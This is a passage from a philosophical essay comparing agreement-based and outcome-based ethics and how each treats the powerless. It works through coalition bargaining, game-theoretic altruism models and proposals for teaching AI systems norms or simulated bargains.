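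The table gives the powerless a place that does not depend on bargaining, but it also raises the question of who decides which row a person belongs in. The Europeans whom Hume criticised thought themselves far above the native peoples of the Americas, and a conqueror could easily describe his rule as care. Capability also varies from one task to another. A woman with an intellectual disability may need help with her bank account but know whom she wants to live with. Ngo can partly answer this because he values both welfare and agency for their own sake, so he can care for the woman and still respect her choice, provided he notices that she has made one.

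### Concern as one more preference

Demski's essay suggests how a coordination account could include concern for others without a separate part for it. He says that if a member of a coalition has egalitarian values or cares about other people's happiness, her allies should support those wishes as far as she has earned their support, and perhaps a little further. So if Ann cares about Cara, the group should take that into account when it divides the fish, and Cara eats because Ann wants her to be fed.

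This describes much of real politics. Britain's Protestant Dissenters had votes and used them on behalf of slaves who had none. But the account has difficulty when no strong party has the preference. If neither Ann nor Ben cares about Cara, she gets nothing, as Little gets nothing from Big in Carlsmith's example. The coalition has made no mistake by its own standards. Demski would admit new members only when they benefit the existing ones, so Cara can't improve her position by asking to join.

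Cara's position is precarious even when Ann cares about her. If Ann injures her hand and catches fewer fish, she earns less support from Ben, and Cara may go hungry as a result. Demski also suggests that a coalition might aim for the highest average welfare, provided nobody is so badly off that they leave. That condition protects Ann and Ben, because the others would be worse off without them, but it doesn't protect Cara, because the others don't need her catch.

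Cruel preferences are a further problem. Demski says allies help one another with what they actually care about, not with what they ideally should care about. Suppose Ann would give up 2 fish to protect a stray dog, and Ben would give up 3 for the chance to torment it. If Ben gives Ann 2½ fish to look away, each is half a fish better off than if they left the dog alone. In this bargain, Ann's pity and Ben's cruelty differ only in how many fish each person would give up. A defender can exclude cruel preferences, but Ben would not agree to that, and the reason for excluding them would have to be what happens to the dog.

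Demski could reply that he never meant the bargain to settle everything. He calls egalitarian concern a matter of a person's own values, separate from the morality that game theory recommends. That reply is fair, but he would concede by making it that Ann's concern has a source outside the coalition.

### Cooperation as a means to good outcomes

The opposite attempt starts from do-gooding. Consequentialism holds that the best act is always the one with the best results, so on this view people should keep promises because trust is useful. One participant in the discussion of Raemon's essay argued that contracts are therefore only a part of consequentialism. Another objected that people will think someone manipulative if they see him weighing the benefits of betraying them against the value of their trust. The first answered that a sensible person would include that loss of trust in the calculation.

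Suppose the grain merchant cares equally about everyone. A buyer gets 1 if he keeps his money. If he pays in advance, he gets 2 if she delivers and 0 if she does not, so he should pay only if he thinks the chance that she will deliver is at least one half. But some hungry village nearly always needs the grain more than he does. If she would send it there whenever that did more good, he will keep his money, and she will have less to give to anyone. She can foresee this, so she has a good reason to deliver whenever he or other buyers would hear that she had not.

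In the remaining cases, nobody will hear of it, and she resembles Hume's sensible knave, except that her motive is generous. The buyer still loses his money. If he finds out, he may admire what she did with it but decide never to pay her in advance again.

She could instead choose rules or a character by their results, and become someone who keeps her word without calculating. This is good practical advice, but it brings back Gauthier's difficulty, because once the buyer has paid, she could do more good by making an exception. Demski and Ngo both turn to theories in which an agent considers how her choice is connected to the choices of others who reason about it. The buyer's decision to pay may depend on his prediction of what she will do later. On such a theory, she should be someone who delivers, and so should deliver, even in a single deal. This helps if he can predict her well, but if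 he is trusting and would have paid anyone, she has no such reason to deliver.

People also need to know how others will treat them after things go wrong. Suppose a worker dies in a factory accident even though the manager followed every safety rule. If only results matter, the company should punish the manager whenever making an example of her would do enough good. A manager who knew this could not rely on following the rules to protect her from punishment.

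People who care about results have a strong reason to want others to value honesty for its own sake, but they may not get the same trust if they themselves value honesty only for its results. Ngo treats cooperation as a means to what he ultimately cares about, but he follows strong principles because people find it hard to calculate all the effects of breaking them. He also suggests that evolution made people care about honesty itself because that was the most robust way to produce cooperation. If so, someone who came to care only about results would lose what made him trustworthy.

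### Why people who care about everyone still need conventions

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have compared two kinds of unselfish agent, and their models show why people would still need conventions however much they cared about one another. An altruist cares about her own payoff and gives some weight to other people's. The other kind, which they call *Homo moralis*, gives some weight to what her own payoff would be if others acted as she does.

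Suppose eleven villagers hold their market on Tuesdays. Each gains 1 for every other trader she meets there, so each gets 10. If they all switched to Saturday, when more customers come, each would gain 2 per trader and get 20. But if one altruist switched alone, she would get nothing and the other ten would drop to 9 each. She should therefore stay with Tuesday however much she cares about the others, and the more she cares, the stronger her reason not to move alone.

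A moralist of Alger and Weibull's kind may move anyway. If *κ* is the weight she gives to the possibility that others do the same, she values going on Saturday at 20*κ* and staying at 10, so she moves when *κ* is above one half. If four villagers reason like this, each of the others can get 8 on Saturday but only 6 on Tuesday, so even the selfish ones follow. If only three do, the others stay, because they would get 6 on Saturday and 7 on Tuesday. The three who moved then get 4 each and the rest get 7, which leaves everyone worse off than before, and a public notice announcing the change of day would have worked better than either kind of virtue.

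Altruism can even make cooperation harder to maintain. Suppose two traders get 3 each for honest dealing and 1 each if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Selfish traders can stay honest by threatening to cheat forever after any betrayal, provided the chance of another deal is at least one half. Now suppose they are friends, and each values the other's payoff half as much as her own:

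| What a trader does | Value to her if her friend is honest | Value to her if her friend cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Deals honestly | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cheats | 5 | 1.5 |

Each is still tempted to cheat. But a trader whose friend has cheated her now does better by staying honest, so she can't credibly threaten to retaliate. Alger and Weibull find that in cases like this the threat fails however patient the traders are. Other punishments might work. Friends who valued each other as much as themselves would not be tempted to cheat, but they would still have to choose a market day.

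Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way also doesn't amount to concern for the powerless. Alger and Weibull's moralist imagines the effect on her own payoff, and she might lose nothing if everyone tormented stray dogs. Similarly, a member of one of the two clans could imagine everyone in both clans keeping slaves and be pleased with the result.

### When the two parts conflict

Raemon came to find it plausible, though he was not sure, that lying to people one has to work with might be worse than allowing the torture and killing of others with whom one cannot coordinate. He reasoned that a group can do very little good once its members stop believing one another. This may justify great care about honesty within a movement that wants to help others, but the ranking is hard to accept because being tortured and killed is far worse than losing some trust in one's colleagues.

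A third participant in the same discussion, a utilitarian, gave coordination a different kind of priority, as a limit on the means people may use even for excellent ends. He compared his moral aims to supporting a political party. A man may think his neighbour's party will do serious harm, but it would not occur to him to poison her tea to stop her voting. The utilitarian likewise keeps his goal of reducing suffering but uses contractualism to decide how to pursue it among people with other goals.

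That seems right when those who will suffer from the outcome also have a say in it, but wrong when the agreement itself harms someone who had no say. Suppose a member of one of the two slaveholding clans has sworn to return runaways, and a runaway asks him to hide her. His oath helps keep the peace, but the clans secured that peace by denying her freedom, and she never agreed to this. He should break his oath. If hiding her would start a war that killed hundreds of children, their deaths, not his oath, would give him a serious reason to hesitate.

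These cases are hard to separate cleanly. The neighbour may be voting for a party that would legalise cruelty to animals, and the animals have no vote, so the poisoner can claim to be breaking a rule for the sake of those it leaves out. One difference is that the poisoner kills someone to get his way, while the man who hides the runaway only refuses to hand her over. Another is that the neighbour might be right about the election and the poisoner wrong. Voting gives them a way to deal with that possibility, which greatly benefits both of them and usually the animals' defenders as well. This supports a strong presumption in favour of shared rules, but one that can be overridden.

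In Moehler's theory, coordination takes priority whenever shared morality fails and violence threatens. This may save lives, but it rewards people who are quick to threaten violence, since they can turn a dispute into one where bargaining power counts. The theory also assumes that people will accept peace on almost any terms. As Messina and Wiens point out, it therefore doesn't apply to anyone who would rather fight than give up a moral principle. That group would include some abolitionists as well as some fanatics.

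### Agreement-based ethics for AI systems

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have norms and institutions for resolving conflict. They therefore want AI systems to learn and follow what each community considers appropriate, rather than look for a goal that all humanity secretly shares. What is appropriate may differ between a comedy-writing program and a kindergarten.

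Every decision about a shared system disappoints somebody, and Leibo and colleagues think a society must keep the losers engaged, or they may become alienated and start a conflict. This gives the winners a reason to consider anyone who could withdraw or fight back, but not a baby or a dog. Leibo and colleagues also treat a person as someone who takes part in a political community, and say that membership depends partly on who recognises whom. Those who can't take part may still benefit from a norm, because a community can disapprove of cruelty to dogs and an AI system can learn that disapproval. If the community approved of the cruelty, the system would learn approval instead. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour is not always morally good, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate.

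Levine and colleagues do not require anyone to be present for the bargain, because their systems would simulate it. In one of their cases, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. A simulated bargain could in principle represent an infant's interests as well as the collaborator's, if the system includes the infant among the parties.

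Their formula multiplies the gains of everyone affected, so much depends on whether the system counts them all. Suppose one arrangement gives two able people 10 each and a powerless third person nothing, while another gives them 9 each and her 1. If the system counts all three, the products are 0 and 81, and it chooses the second. If it counts only the two, the products are 100 and 81, and it chooses the first. The formula protects her very strongly once the system counts her, but it doesn't determine whether the system does. And if the two could take everything anyway, there would be no bargain to simulate.

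Levine and colleagues also describe a simpler method that gives fixed weights to different people's welfare, and they suggest that equal weights might be a reasonable default. Equal weights would help the powerless much more reliably than bargaining would. But strong parties bargaining for themselves would have little reason to accept equal weights, so the default depends on an impartial concern that bargaining doesn't provide.

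Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a bargain chose the right answer almost every time, while models told to follow rules often failed in those harder cases. But the researchers had used the ideal bargain to decide which answers were right, so the results show that language models can apply the method but leave open whether it gives the right answer about someone with whom nobody needs to bargain.
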